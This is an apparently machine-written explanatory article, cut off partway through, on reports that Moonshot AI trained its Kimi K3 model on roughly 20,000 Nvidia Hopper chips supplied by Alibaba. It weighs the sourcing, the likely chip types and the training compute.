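# The Bloomberg report that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips supplied by Alibaba

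## Who are Moonshot and Alibaba, and what is Kimi K3?

Kimi K3 is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced it on 16 July 2026. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that Moonshot has an agreement with the Chinese technology group Alibaba to use about 20,000 chips from the American company Nvidia. According to Reuters' summary, those chips supply a key portion of the computing power behind Moonshot's Kimi models.

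### The two companies

Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive, co-founded the company in 2023, four years after he finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Moonshot's Chinese name means "the dark side of the moon", and *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan* (O'Brien, 2026) mentions Yang's love of Pink Floyd. In May 2026 the company raised $2 billion at a valuation of more than $20 billion, and its financial adviser put its annual recurring revenue above $200 million, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026). Its backers include the Chinese technology firms Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan, and the investment firm HSG.

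Moonshot's managers often present the company as having to work with limited computing power. "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," its president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum in early 2026. Several American companies already build on Moonshot's earlier models. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used a Kimi model to help build its own coding agent, and the delivery company DoorDash uses another Kimi model for some of its simpler work.

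Alibaba is much larger and older than Moonshot. People outside China know it mainly for online shopping, but it also rents out computing power through Alibaba Cloud and develops its own language models under the name Qwen. DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026) treats Alibaba Cloud and Ascend, the AI chip line of the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, as China's two major AI computing ecosystems. Both supported K3 as soon as Moonshot released it. Alibaba is also an investor in Moonshot, a competitor, and the reported supplier of its chips.

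### What Moonshot released

On 16 July Moonshot opened K3 to users through its own apps and a paid service for programmers. On 27 July it published the model's parameters, a technical report and some of its training software, according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a model that are set during training and determine what it produces. K3 is called an open-weight model because anyone can download its weights. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. K3 has its own licence, which allows commercial use with restrictions, according to the *Kimi K3* page of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

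Moonshot says K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, from the engineering newsletter codepointer, gives a more exact figure of 2.78 trillion. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) ranked K3 as the largest open-source model in the world. Moonshot's previous generation, Kimi K2, had 1 trillion parameters.

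K3 uses only some of those parameters at a time. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word, and in a simple design every token passes through the whole network. K3 is a mixture of experts, which means that most of its parameters are in many small sub-networks, the experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model has 93 layers, which process a token one after another, and 92 of them each have their own pool of 896 experts. When a token reaches one of these layers, a small component called the router scores every expert in the pool, and the 16 with the highest scores process the token. Two further experts in each of these layers process every token. The name "expert" is a little misleading, as codepointer points out, because the sub-networks are all trained together from the start.

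K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters in total and activates 104.2 billion of them for any one token. That is just under 4 percent of the model, although a token uses only 16 of the 896 experts in each layer, which is under 2 percent. The dimensions on Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, explain the difference. Each expert consists of three grids of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters. Across 92 layers, all the experts add up to about 2.72 trillion parameters, nearly the entire model, while the 16 that a token uses in each layer add up to about 49 billion. The other 55 billion or so activated parameters are in the parts of the network that every token passes through.

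The activated figure matters most for estimating training cost because it determines how much arithmetic each token requires. Moonshot's Kimi Team reported 32 billion activated parameters for K2 in *Kimi K2* (2025), so K3 needs more than three times as much arithmetic per token as K2.

Other parts of the design reduce the computation K3 needs. In an ordinary language model, the work for each new token grows with the length of the text before it, because the model compares the token with all the earlier ones. Most of K3's layers replace that comparison with a running memory of fixed size, so the work per token in those layers stays constant however long the text is. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which examines the configuration file that Moonshot published, counts 69 such layers and 24 ordinary ones. This helps K3 handle inputs of about a million tokens, or about 1,500 pages.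 In the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot estimates that the new design and better training data together improve "scaling efficiency" about 2.5 times over K2, which means K3 should get the same improvement from roughly two-fifths of the computation. That is the developer's own estimate, but if it is roughly right, Moonshot needed fewer chips than K3's size alone would suggest.

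### How good K3 was, and where it stands now

In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI ranked K3 behind Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, two American models whose weights are private, and ahead of the other models it had tested. Independent testing gave a similar order. On 17 July, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third, with 57 points on an index that combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. By the end of the month, K3 was fourth of 580 models. The table compares it with some of the others, using July scores from codepointer and Artificial Analysis.

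| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Index score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | not public | 59.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | not public | 58.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.78 trillion | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | not public | 55.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 753 billion | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 44 |

K3 led the next open-weight model, GLM-5.2, by six points, though it is nearly four times as large. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks at a computer's command line, Moonshot measured 88.3 percent for K3 and cited 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5 without outside tools, about ten points below Claude Fable 5. K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, but on 35 percent of the tasks, Anthropic's usage rules blocked a Fable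 5 request and an older Claude model took over. Moonshot acknowledges that this may have lowered Fable 5's score.

K3 also topped the evaluation platform Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites). But on launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) included a warning that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate K3's reliability in real work. The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead, whom O'Brien quotes, called the reaction to K3 an "overreaction".

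Moonshot has since replaced K3 as its leading model with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 23 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with substantially more post-training, the later stage of training that improves a model's skill at particular kinds of work. The files were on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, by early November. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the new model a score of 55 on a revised version of the index. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) places it behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

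K3 scored 44 on the revised index, according to Schock (2026) in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*, who took the number from the news site The Decoder. The drop from 57 reflects the change of tests and does not mean that K3 became worse. By 4 December, even K3.1 Pro, still among the strongest open-weight models, trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*. K3 still matters to the question of chips because K3.1 Pro starts from the parameters that K3's training produced.

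### Chips, clusters and computing power

Nearly all large language models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first designed them to draw images, but they are also well suited to the arithmetic in neural networks. A cluster is a large set of GPUs connected by a fast network so that they can work together on one job.

The usual unit for that work is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. According to codepointer, an Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion FLOP a second in a number format common in training. Each activated parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so K3 needs about 210 billion FLOP to process a token once. If every token used all 2.78 trillion parameters, K3 would need about 27 times as many.

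With a mixture of experts, this saving comes with more traffic between chips. K3's experts don't all fit on one chip, so developers spread them over many, and each token has to be sent to the chips that hold its 16 experts. The other chips then have to wait for the one with the most tokens to process. During training, Moonshot kept the load even by adjusting the router's scores after each step. It also halved the width of the data sent to the experts, which reduces network traffic. Even for running the finished model, Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more closely linked chips. How well the chips in a cluster are connected therefore matters as well as how many there are.

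Moonshot needs computing clusters both to train its models and to run them for users. In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and software adjusts its parameters to reduce the errors. For K2, this stage covered 15.5 trillion tokens. Running the finished model to answer users, known as serving, can also take a great deal of computing capacity. Three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its available computing power, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

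Training and serving overlap in post-training. Part of K3's post-training was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software strengthens whatever led to success. According to codepointer, K3 made its attempts inside 51 million small virtual computers. Generating an attempt involves much the same work for a chip as answering a customer. A report that certain chips are "behind" a model can therefore refer to training, serving or both.

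Nvidia releases its chips in generations, each a family of products with a common design. It launched the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and several variants, in 2022. The next generation, Blackwell, is faster and includes the B200, B300 and GB300. The 20,000 chips in the Bloomberg report are Hopper chips, so they are at least one generation behind Nvidia's best. Moonshot had not disclosed what hardware it used to build K3 when O'Brien wrote about the company two days after the launch.

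A Chinese company's access to such chips is a political question because the United States, China's main rival in AI, restricts their sale to China and bars the sale of Blackwell chips to Chinese firms. Officials in Washington therefore ask whether the developer of a strong Chinese model got round the rules. In July, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of doing so, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

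## What did Bloomberg report, and how firm is each claim?

About a week after Kratsios accused Moonshot of using banned chips, Bloomberg reported on another source of the company's computing power, its investor Alibaba. The Next Web, a technology news site, dates the article to Thursday (30 July 2026), while Anhata Rooprai's summary for Reuters dates it to Friday, 31 July. Both are probably right, because Friday morning in Asia is still Thursday evening in the United States. Many retellings came out in August, which can make the news look more recent than it is.

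### The claims and the people behind them

Bloomberg cited unnamed "people familiar with the matter", according to Rooprai. Asia Tech Review's newsletter article *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3* describes some of these people in more detail. Several people close to Moonshot identified the chips as H200s, the most powerful of Nvidia's Hopper chips. One person who knew how Moonshot obtains its hardware told Bloomberg about the company's access to the newer Blackwell chips.

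Two of the claims have some support from outside Bloomberg. Kratsios had already alleged that Moonshot used Blackwell chips in Thailand (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*), although Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with him (Stan, 2026, *White House*). The Information also reported on Moonshot's search for more chips in *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model*.

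| Bloomberg's claim | Who supports it | Who disputes it | What remains unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot has an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips | Unnamed people familiar with the matter; Alibaba in part, according to Asia Tech Review | No known denial | Start and end dates, price, location, owner of the chips |
| They are Hopper chips, and specifically H200s | Several unnamed people close to Moonshot | Alibaba denies supplying H200s | Which Hopper chips they are, if not H200s |
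| They provide a key portion of the computing power behind the Kimi models | Unnamed people familiar with the matter | No known denial | The percentage, the split between training and serving, the share of the chips used for K3 |
| Alibaba expects the companies it backs to use its cloud | Bloomberg's reporting only | No known denial | Whether Moonshot's contract requires it |
| Moonshot can use Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia | One unnamed person; Kratsios made a similar accusation | Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with Kratsios | Whether Moonshot rents the chips or buys them |
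| Moonshot wants more chips to train its next model | Bloomberg's sources; The Information | No known denial | How many chips, and from whom |

The firmest claim about Alibaba is that it had an agreement with Moonshot. Alibaba had a chance to deny this and objected only to the type of chip. Asia Tech Review reports that Alibaba confirmed renting some Nvidia capacity to Moonshot. A confirmation from a named party would be much better evidence than silence. But The Next Web reports that Alibaba did not deny the arrangement and declined to identify the chips. Since only Asia Tech Review mentions a confirmation, it is safer to say that Alibaba has not denied the agreement than that it has admitted it. Even if Alibaba did confirm renting "some" capacity, the figure of 20,000 would still come entirely from unnamed people.

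Reuters could not independently confirm the report, so it is not a second source for the agreement. News agencies often include this caveat when they pass on another outlet's exclusive, and it does not mean that Reuters found a reason for doubt. Newsletters and technology sites are not second sources either, because their retellings all draw on the Bloomberg article. The main new evidence in the early coverage is a statement that Alibaba emailed to Reuters.

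The people close to Moonshot may also have had a motive for talking. Kratsios had just accused the company of relying on banned chips, and his accusation would look less serious if most of Moonshot's computing power came from older chips at a Chinese cloud company. But a person familiar with Moonshot also told Bloomberg about the Blackwell channel, which did not help the company, so it is harder to dismiss the whole account as public relations.

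Alibaba's expectation that companies it invests in will use its cloud makes the agreement more plausible, but that expectation is not necessarily a condition of investment. Rooprai attributes this claim to Bloomberg's report, along with the claim that some Alibaba employees were disappointed when Kimi overtook their company's own Qwen models, but doesn't identify Bloomberg's source for either.

No account gives the agreement's price or dates. The Next Web says the chips' location is unclear, and adds that Chinese cloud companies have sometimes rented restricted chips that foreign firms own overseas, then re-leased the capacity to customers in China. If Alibaba did this, it does not own the chips it supplied. It is also unclear how closely the chips are connected. Rooprai refers to a single cluster, but journalists use that word loosely. Chips spread over several distant data centres would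 be better suited to answering users than to one large training run.

### What Alibaba denied

Alibaba's spokesperson told Reuters, "The alleged supply of H200 chips to Moonshot from us is completely groundless." In that sentence, the spokesperson denied only that Alibaba supplied H200 chips to Moonshot. Alibaba did not deny there that it has an agreement with Moonshot, that the agreement covers about 20,000 chips, or that Nvidia made them.

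The simplest way to reconcile this statement with Bloomberg's report is to suppose that Alibaba provides another type of Hopper chip, such as the H100, H800 or H20. The people close to Moonshot would then be wrong only about the exact product. Another possibility is that the H200s belonged to another company and Alibaba only arranged access to them, so Alibaba might not describe them as coming "from us". No source reports such an arrangement.

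There may also be no agreement at all. Alibaba's statement about H200s would still be true, because it would be supplying no chips of any kind. But Alibaba would then have had an obvious reason to deny the whole story, and it did not. Its silence on the agreement is therefore some evidence that one exists, although companies often decline to discuss their customers.

The type of chip matters for judging Bloomberg's whole report, as well as for estimating how much computing power Moonshot had. Moonshot's engineers would know which chips they were using, because an H200 has much more memory than an H100 and software has to take account of that. If Alibaba is right about the H200s, Bloomberg's sources got the chip wrong and may have heard about the cluster second-hand, which would make the figure of 20,000 less reliable too. If Alibaba is wrong, or chose its words to mislead, the rest of the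 sources' account becomes more credible.

### "A key portion of" and "trained on"

The accounts differ most importantly in how they connect the chips to K3. Rooprai's summary says the cluster accounts for "a key portion of the computing power behind Moonshot's Kimi models". A Chinese article published by Sina on 3 August, *据报获月之暗面算力大单！阿里巴巴大涨超7%* (2026), says in almost the same words that the hardware makes up a considerable part of the computing power the Kimi models use. Neither claims that Moonshot trained K3 on this cluster.

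Other accounts do say that Moonshot trained K3 on Alibaba's chips. The Next Web opens with that claim, putting the cluster at 20,000 chips, and then adds that they form a substantial portion of Moonshot's total computing capacity. Asia Tech Review likewise reports that K3 "was trained on" the Alibaba cluster. The headline of Radio Seoul's *Bloomberg* (2026) continues "Moonshot AI Trained Kimi K3 on Alibaba-Provided Nvidia Chips", but the article says more broadly that Moonshot "developed" K3 with Alibaba's infrastructure. All three attribute the claim to Bloomberg, so the stronger wording may have started there. Even so, the more detailed sentence about a portion of the computing power supports a weaker claim than the headline.

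An anonymous repost, *Alibaba Bankrolled Kimi K3 With 20,000 Nvidia Chips*, goes further still, claiming that Alibaba handed Moonshot the infrastructure to build K3 and that Bloomberg had "confirmed" the agreement. But Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not confirm their account. Even the repost later describes the hardware as a substantial portion of the computing power behind the Kimi family.

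The weaker wording does not give the size of the portion or separate training from serving. It also covers the Kimi models as a group, which includes older models as well as K3.

People could reasonably call either 40 or 80 percent of Moonshot's computing power "a key portion", but the difference affects whether Moonshot needed Alibaba's cluster to train K3. If the 20,000 chips were 80 percent, all of Moonshot's hardware would be equivalent to 25,000 such chips, and it would be hard to see how the company could have trained K3, its largest model, without the cluster. If they were 40 percent, the total would be equivalent to 50,000 chips. Moonshot would then have had the equivalent of 30,000 chips elsewhere and could have trained K3 entirely on those.

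The timing is just as uncertain. Moonshot had finished training K3 by the time it announced the model on 16 July, and Bloomberg's sources described the company's computing power about two weeks later. Without the contract's starting date, nobody outside the companies can tell whether Alibaba's chips were available for all of K3's training, only the last part, or only afterwards. By late July Moonshot also needed chips to serve K3's users, since demand had forced it to stop taking new subscribers, so its use of a cluster then doesn't show that the cluster had trained K3.

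Neither Sina nor Reuters reports when the companies made the agreement. Sina's headline describes it as a big computing order that Alibaba had reportedly won, which readers could easily take to mean new business, but the agreement may already have been months old. Sina also connects Bloomberg's report to a 7 percent rise in Alibaba's Hong Kong shares early that Monday, to HK$125.3, their highest price since 3 June. That rise doesn't show whether the agreement was new.

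Another difficulty with the stronger claim is that Moonshot may have used other chips for K3. A day or two before Bloomberg's article, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reported the US government's account that Moonshot had bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models. If Moonshot did part of K3's training on those systems, it would be wrong to say simply that it trained K3 on 20,000 Hopper chips, though the Hopper chips could still provide a key portion of its computing power.

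Some retellings do not clearly separate the two sets of chips. Asia Tech Review suggests that the Alibaba cluster was in Thailand, and presents Kratsios's claim about Blackwell chips as a third account of what Alibaba supplied, alongside the H200 claim and Alibaba's denial. But Kratsios had spoken about chips in Thailand more than a week earlier, without connecting them to Alibaba. Rooprai and The Next Web both treat the Hopper chips and the Blackwell access as separate. If they are separate, Kratsios and Bloomberg's sources do not contradict each other, because Moonshot could have been using both.

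Under the weaker wording, the cluster may have done all of K3's training, some of it or none, so any conclusion that depends on exactly 20,000 chips calls for caution. The report would prove that a company can build one of the world's best models with a fairly small number of old chips only if Moonshot trained K3 on this cluster and nothing else. A calculation can show whether 20,000 Hopper chips would have been enough to train K3, but not whether Moonshot used them to do it.

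### Replies and further reports since July

Moonshot does not appear to have answered the July report, and Bloomberg does not appear to have corrected it. Reuters could not reach Moonshot outside business hours, and the White House, the US Commerce Department and Nvidia did not immediately respond. Moonshot's silence is weak evidence for or against the report, because a private company has little reason to discuss its suppliers while American officials are examining them.

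Moonshot did respond to a later Bloomberg report about different chips. On 10 November Bloomberg reported that, according to financing documents, Moonshot had agreed in August to rent 32 servers with Blackwell chips in China. Moonshot disputed the documents' accuracy and denied any business relationship with the servers' owner, according to Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*. It did not confirm or deny the agreement with Alibaba in that reply. Bloomberg's November report drew on written records whose details others could try to check, while its July article relied on what people told its reporters.

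Moonshot's search for more chips is much better supported than it was in July. On 29 July, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) linked the search to a planned model significantly larger than K3. In November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described attempts to rent chips in Europe. Moonshot mainly wanted that capacity to run its models but also asked about training clusters, according to *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* (Tom's Hardware). The same month, *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* (The Information) cited two people who said Moonshot had dropped a plan to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Like Bloomberg's report, these rely heavily on unnamed people, but they come from several newsrooms and describe separate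 attempts in different countries. The agreement with Alibaba has had no comparable follow-up, and the claims about its size and purpose still rest on Bloomberg's original sources.

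## Which Hopper chips were they?

Bloomberg's sources and Alibaba disagree about whether the roughly 20,000 chips are H200s. Nvidia has made at least three other Hopper chips that could fill such a cluster: the H100, the H800 and the H20. The H20 does arithmetic at less than a sixth of the speed of the others, so two clusters of 20,000 Hopper chips could differ greatly in computing power.

### How the four chips differ

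The H100 is the standard Hopper chip, and the H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory. Nvidia designed the H800 and the H20 for Chinese customers, to comply with the US export limits at the time. The H800 has slower links between chips. After the US government tightened the limits in October 2023, Nvidia released the H20, which has full-speed links but far less computing power. The table gives the usual specifications for the versions used in large servers.

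| Chip | Peak dense 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP a second) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Chip-to-chip link speed (gigabytes a second, both directions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | 990 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H200 | 990 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 |

The first column of figures matters most for training. "Dense" means that the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed, but a chip reaches it only when half of the numbers are zeros in a set pattern. Moonshot used the 16-bit format for most of the arithmetic in its previous generation of models. These chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but according to *Kimi K2*, Moonshot's engineers used those only to store some data, because early tests suggested that 8-bit arithmetic might make the model worse.

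At peak speed, 20,000 H200s could perform about 20 billion billion FLOP a second, and 20,000 H20s about 3 billion billion, which about 3,000 H200s would match.

The H20 is much better at serving. A model writes an answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips read many parameters from memory but do fairly little arithmetic with them, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed. The H20 has about a fifth more bandwidth than the H100, and it also has more memory. K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, so one copy of the model needs at least 20 H100s or H800s, but only 17 H20s or 12 H200s, before counting the memory needed for users' text. A cluster of 20,000 H20s would therefore be large for serving and modest for training. Either kind of cluster could provide "a key portion" of the computing power behind Moonshot's models.

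The H800's slower links are a smaller handicap. They matter because a mixture of experts sends so many tokens from chip to chip, but they connect only the eight chips inside one server. Each server in the cluster Moonshot used for K2 had eight network connections of 400 gigabits a second, which gives each chip 50 gigabytes a second in each direction. Even an H800's internal links carry 200 gigabytes a second each way, so the network is the bottleneck between servers whichever Hopper chip they contain. Moonshot spread K2's experts over groups of 16 chips, or two servers, and scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while calculating.

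The H100, H800 and H200 all have the same peak arithmetic speed. If Alibaba's denial is true because it supplied H100s or H800s, the cluster could do about as much training as one made of H200s. Its training capacity would be much lower only if the chips were H20s.

### What Moonshot has published about its hardware

Moonshot wrote in its July 2025 report on K2 that it had trained the model on H800s, but it did not give the number of chips or their owner. The training software could run on any multiple of 32 servers, so the smallest possible cluster was 32 servers, with 256 chips.

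Moonshot trained K2 on H800s, so they are a realistic candidate for K3 too. Nvidia could sell them to China only until late 2023, but three-year-old chips still work, and a company whose software already ran well on a large H800 cluster would have little reason to give it up. Alibaba may have owned the H800s used for K2, and the compute agreement may cover the same chips, but no source reports this.

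K3's size is a reason to think Moonshot used H200s, which have more memory than H100s or H800s. Moonshot divided each working copy of K2 among 256 chips, and K2's parameters and the other numbers needed to update them took up about 30 of the 80 gigabytes on each chip. K3 has 2.7 times as many parameters, so with the same arrangement this data would take up about 80 gigabytes per chip. That is all the memory of an H100 or H800, but only a little over half that of an H200. Moonshot could have divided each copy among 512 chips instead, so it didn't need H200s, though they would have been convenient.

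Moonshot has published much less about the hardware for K3 itself. It mentions no chip in the abstract of its 47-page technical report, and neither of two long articles about the report names a training cluster. The one by codepointer covers three parts of the report, including the training software, while *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives a broader overview. codepointer does say that Moonshot kept its reinforcement learning experiments with million-token texts within "a few hundred GPUs", but doesn't specify the type. Moonshot may still have identified its chips in a passage that both articles leave out.

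The launch post gives a small clue in its description of a test in which K3 and several rivals rewrote kernels, the small programs that carry out a GPU's calculations, to make them run faster. In a copy of the post saved from Moonshot's .com site on 16 July, Moonshot AI wrote that the test used "NVIDIA H200" chips and chips from another vendor. In a copy saved from its .ai site on 17 August, it wrote "NVIDIA Hopper GPUs" instead, and added H20s to the notes on two other tests.

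Moonshot may have edited the post between those dates, or the two sites may have differed from the start. An edit seems more likely, because the August copy also has several new notes unrelated to chips, such as the one about Claude Fable 5's blocked requests. Kratsios's accusation, Bloomberg's article and Alibaba's denial all came in that month, so Moonshot had a reason to be less specific. But the change could also be innocent. The July wording could have been a typing error, since "H20" and "H200" differ by a single zero, although Moonshot would then more naturally have corrected it to "H20". The test could also have involved more than one kind of Hopper chip.

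The July wording concerns a test machine, not the training cluster. Moonshot could have rented a few H200s from a cloud company for such a test. A third party ran the evaluation of Claude Fable 5, so some of the H200s may not have been Moonshot's.

There is better evidence that Moonshot used H20s. Some tasks in SWE-Marathon, the test of long programming jobs, require code that runs fast enough on a GPU, and Moonshot reset the speed thresholds to suit an H20. It dates the version it adapted to 9 July, a week before the launch. For PostTrain Bench, which tests whether a model can improve another model by training it, Moonshot used H20s instead of the official version's H100s. The July post already included the scores for both tests, so Moonshot had been using H20s before Bloomberg's article, even if it did not mention them until later.

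It is a little odd that Moonshot used H20s for PostTrain Bench if it had thousands of H200s. Moonshot took the scores of some rivals, including Claude Opus 4.8, from the official results on H100s, so testing K3 on a much slower chip probably put it at a disadvantage. An H200 would have been a close substitute for an H100. Perhaps Moonshot had no H200s, or was using them all for more important work.

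Moonshot's engineers also used H20s to test their software. Moonshot AI's *FlashKDA*, the code for the layers that give K3 its fixed-size memory, requires a Hopper chip or a newer one, and its accompanying performance results are from H20s. Moonshot also used H20s to compare MoonEP, its program for sending tokens to experts on other chips, with an existing program, Open Source For You reported. Those comparisons needed only eight chips at a time, which fit in one server, so they show that Moonshot had some H20s but not that it had 20,000. A company with several types of chip might also do its routine testing on the slowest and save the rest for training.

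### Could Alibaba have had H200s in time?

Alibaba may have been able to buy H200s in 2026. Finviz's *Alibaba Backed Moonshot AI Upgrades Its Flagship Model* cites a 28 January Reuters report that the Chinese government had allowed Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 of them in total. Moonshot's 20,000 would be less than 5 percent of that, so Alibaba would not have had to give up much of its own supply.

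But approval to buy the chips doesn't mean Alibaba had them. Nvidia still had to get them through American export procedures and deliver them, and Alibaba had to install and connect them. The Reuters report covers only the approvals, and no public record confirms a delivery to Alibaba.

Even if the H200s had arrived promptly, Moonshot would have had little time to train K3 on them. It launched the model on 16 July, less than six months after the approvals. The first stage of training must have ended well before then, because Moonshot still had to post-train the model, and an early version of K3 was already doing most of the team's kernel work late in the project. Moonshot could more easily have used H200s that arrived in the spring for the later stages of training, or for serving K3 to users, than for all of the training. Bloomberg's sources could therefore be right that Moonshot was using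 Alibaba's H200s at the end of July, even if it had trained most of K3 on other chips.

Alibaba's denial is harder to explain if its H200s were legal imports. With approval from Beijing and a licence from Washington, it could have said so or declined to comment. It might still have had a reason to deny supplying the chips, for example if either government had attached conditions to their use. Without knowing those conditions, it is more natural to read "completely groundless" as evidence that the chips were not H200s Alibaba itself had bought and installed in China. The denial is easier to explain if another company owned the chips.

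### Which type is most likely?

Each of the four types has something in its favour, but the evidence comes in different forms:

| Chip | Evidence for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | Several people close to Moonshot named it; the July launch post mentions it in a test | Alibaba's denial; no known delivery |
| H20 | Moonshot used H20s for evaluations and software tests | Nobody has linked them to the agreement; weak for training |
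| H800 | Moonshot trained K2 on H800s | Nobody has linked them to the agreement; no sales to China since 2023 |
| H100 | Compatible with Alibaba's denial | No direct evidence; Moonshot replaced H100s with H20s in a test |

The H200 is the best-supported answer, though not a secure one. Several people with reported knowledge of the agreement named it, and no one with such knowledge has named another type. Bloomberg's sources were close to the customer, but the denial came from the supplier, which also knows what it supplied.

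Confusion between the H20 and the H200 would explain most of the evidence. Moonshot would have been using a large number of H20s, some people would have mistakenly called them H200s, and Alibaba could truthfully deny having supplied any H200s. Several people would be unlikely to make the same mistake unless they all got the information from one source. But the possibility matters because a cluster of H20s could do 85 percent less arithmetic than the same number of H200s.

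The cluster could also contain a mix of Hopper chips. Bloomberg's figure is for the chips covered by an agreement, which a cloud company might fill with whatever it has available. Moonshot would then probably use each type for a different job, because chips in a single training run regularly have to wait for one another. H200s alongside H20s would spend much of their time idle unless Moonshot gave them a larger share of the work.

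It makes sense to estimate training time once for the H100, H800 and H200 together and separately for the H20. An estimate that assumes H200s without mentioning the H20 leaves out the largest uncertainty about the hardware.

### Where the chips may be

No source has established where the cluster is. Alibaba Cloud has data centres in China and several other countries, so knowing the supplier doesn't identify the country. The cluster's size doesn't identify it either, because one large data centre can supply the power needed. At 700 watts each, 20,000 H200s would draw 14 megawatts, plus the power for the rest of the servers and their cooling.

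The type of chip would be a good clue to where the chips are. Nvidia made H800s and H20s for the Chinese market, and a data centre operator elsewhere would have had little reason to choose them over H100s or H200s. If Alibaba supplied H800s or H20s, they are very probably in China. H100s would suggest a location outside China, since Nvidia could not freely sell them to Chinese companies. H200s could also be abroad, or they could have recently arrived in China under the January approvals.

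This clue is not conclusive, because restricted chips reportedly reach China. Ferreira reported that Moonshot had bypassed both Chinese import controls and American export controls to obtain Blackwell systems. According to the disputed financing documents that Stan described, there are also Blackwell servers in China. If Blackwell chips can get into the country without permission, so can older H100s and H200s.

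One possible explanation of Alibaba's denial is that it re-leased H200s that a foreign firm owned overseas, a practice The Next Web described. Moonshot's staff would then have seen H200s on their screens even though Alibaba did not own them.

Rooprai's summary mentions Southeast Asia only in connection with Moonshot's Blackwell chips, which is weak evidence that the Alibaba cluster is somewhere else, most likely in China. If the cluster serves Moonshot's Chinese users, a site in China would also make sense, because their requests would not have to cross the border. Distance to users doesn't matter for training, which Moonshot could run from Beijing wherever the chips were.

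## Could 20,000 Hopper chips have trained Kimi K3, and in how long?

Twenty thousand H100s, H800s or H200s with a fast network between them could probably have finished K3's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, in two to ten weeks. The same number of H20s would have needed between three and a half months and well over a year. Both ranges are wide because outsiders have to guess how many tokens K3 learned from and how close to their peak speed the chips ran.

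### How much arithmetic the training took

Researchers usually estimate the computation in pre-training with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × activated parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP required per activated parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes 2 of them, one multiplication and one addition. Software then compares the prediction with the real next token and works backwards through the network, layer by layer, to find what caused the error. This backward pass takes about 4 FLOP per parameter because every layer requires two calculations, each as large as the one used for the prediction. One is for how the layer's own parameters should change, and the other is for how its input should have been different, which is used to correct the layer before it.

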